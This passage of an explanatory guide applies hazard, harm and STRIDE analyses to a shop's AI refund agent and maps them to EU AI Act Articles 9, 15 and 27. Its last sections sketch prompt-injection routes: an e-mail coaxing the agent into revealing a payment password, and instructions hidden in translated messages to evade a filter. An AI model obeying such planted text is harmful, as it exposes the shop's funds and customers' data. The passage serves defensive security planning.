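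Several groups want language models to do some of the work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software and reports high accuracy when testing it on STPA models that engineers had built for real systems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) considers how a tool that helps with safety analysis can itself cause accidents. Running STPA on such a tool showed that it could e-mail a report with unresolved errors, or credit results to the wrong version of a model. Someone could also tamper with the description of a system to steer the analysis, which is an ordinary STRIDE threat to the safety team's own software.

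A more basic doubt is whether a finished analysis shows that a system is safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether Leveson's approach will work as well for AI, and warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more readily people may take passing it as proof of safety. The shop's tables have this weakness because they look thorough but leave out anything the shop did not include in the system, such as the courier who loses parcels on their way back.

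### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) makes some of this compulsory for systems that it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, but not ordinary shop refunds. The kettle shop would therefore be doing all three analyses by choice, but a company that sells a hiring screen would have to do some of this work.

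| Article | Who has to comply | What the article requires | Nearest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | The provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name | A risk management process, throughout the system's life, for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Hazard analysis and harm analysis |
| 15 | The provider | Suitable accuracy, robustness against errors, and security against attack | STRIDE for attacks, hazard analysis for errors |
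| 27 | Some deployers, who use the system in their work | An assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, before first use | Harm analysis |

Article 9 covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks when people use the system as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. Providers have to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. A STRIDE review alone would not satisfy this article, because it would miss risks such as bias in a hiring screen.

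Article 15 covers both accidents and attacks. It calls for resilience to errors and faults, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with the AI, and for protection against unauthorized outsiders who try to change what the system does. The attacks it names include data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. A STRIDE team that reads "tampering" narrowly could overlook those inputs, as Shostack's exchange with Microsoft over the X-ray showed.

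Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that buys a hiring screen has to do the assessment, but a private employer that buys the same one generally does not. The council has to describe how and how often it will use the screen, which groups the screen is likely to affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the council will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then has to notify the national authority of the results.

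None of the three articles prescribes a method such as STRIDE or STPA. The duties were to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, and a year later for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 9 and 15 follow both dates, but Article 27 covers only the listed uses, so it starts on December 2, 2027.

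### Two handovers

The shop could do all three analyses well and still lose money if the people doing them don't talk to each other. It needs a plan for two situations.

An attacker can set off a hazard that the safety analysis already lists. Suppose the team found the double refund but put off fixing it. About 20 honest customers a month write again before their money arrives, and at €60 each, the extra refunds cost €1,200 a month. Then a fraudster notices. He buys a €200 mixer, returns it, and asks four times where his money is. The agent sends him €800 that he isn't owed. With 100 accounts he could take €80,000. The hazard is the same, but its frequency now depends on how often he chooses to exploit it.

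The people who wrote the hazard list should therefore give it to whoever runs the STRIDE review, who should ask whether an outsider could cause each hazard on purpose. If so, the repair should move up the queue, and a different repair may be needed. Telling the agent to apologize and ask the customer to wait five days would satisfy most honest customers, but only a refund service that rejects second payments would stop the fraudster.

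The other handover goes from safety to security, when an accident gives an attacker a way in. One evening, an update breaks the refund service and claims pile up. To help, a support worker copies the shop's password for the payment company into the agent's instructions and tells it to pay customers directly. The agent clears the queue by morning. The safety team records a six-hour delay, well within the 14 days, and closes the incident.

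But the agent now holds a password that a cleverly worded e-mail might get it to reveal. Its payments also bypass the refund service, which enforces the €200 limit and checks for second payments. Nothing on the hazard list has happened yet, so the safety team has no reason to reopen the incident. A security engineer would see the problem at once on a diagram that showed the new arrow from the agent to the payment company. Each incident report should therefore list what people changed to get the system working again, and someone should redraw the diagram and repeat the STRIDE questions for whatever is new.

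Planned repairs need the same check. To help customers who write in a second language, the shop might send their e-mails to an outside translation company before the agent reads them. That company would see customers' names and addresses and could alter what they wrote. Translation would also give a fraudster a new way to hide instructions if the shop's filter checks the original e-mail for suspicious text but not the translation.
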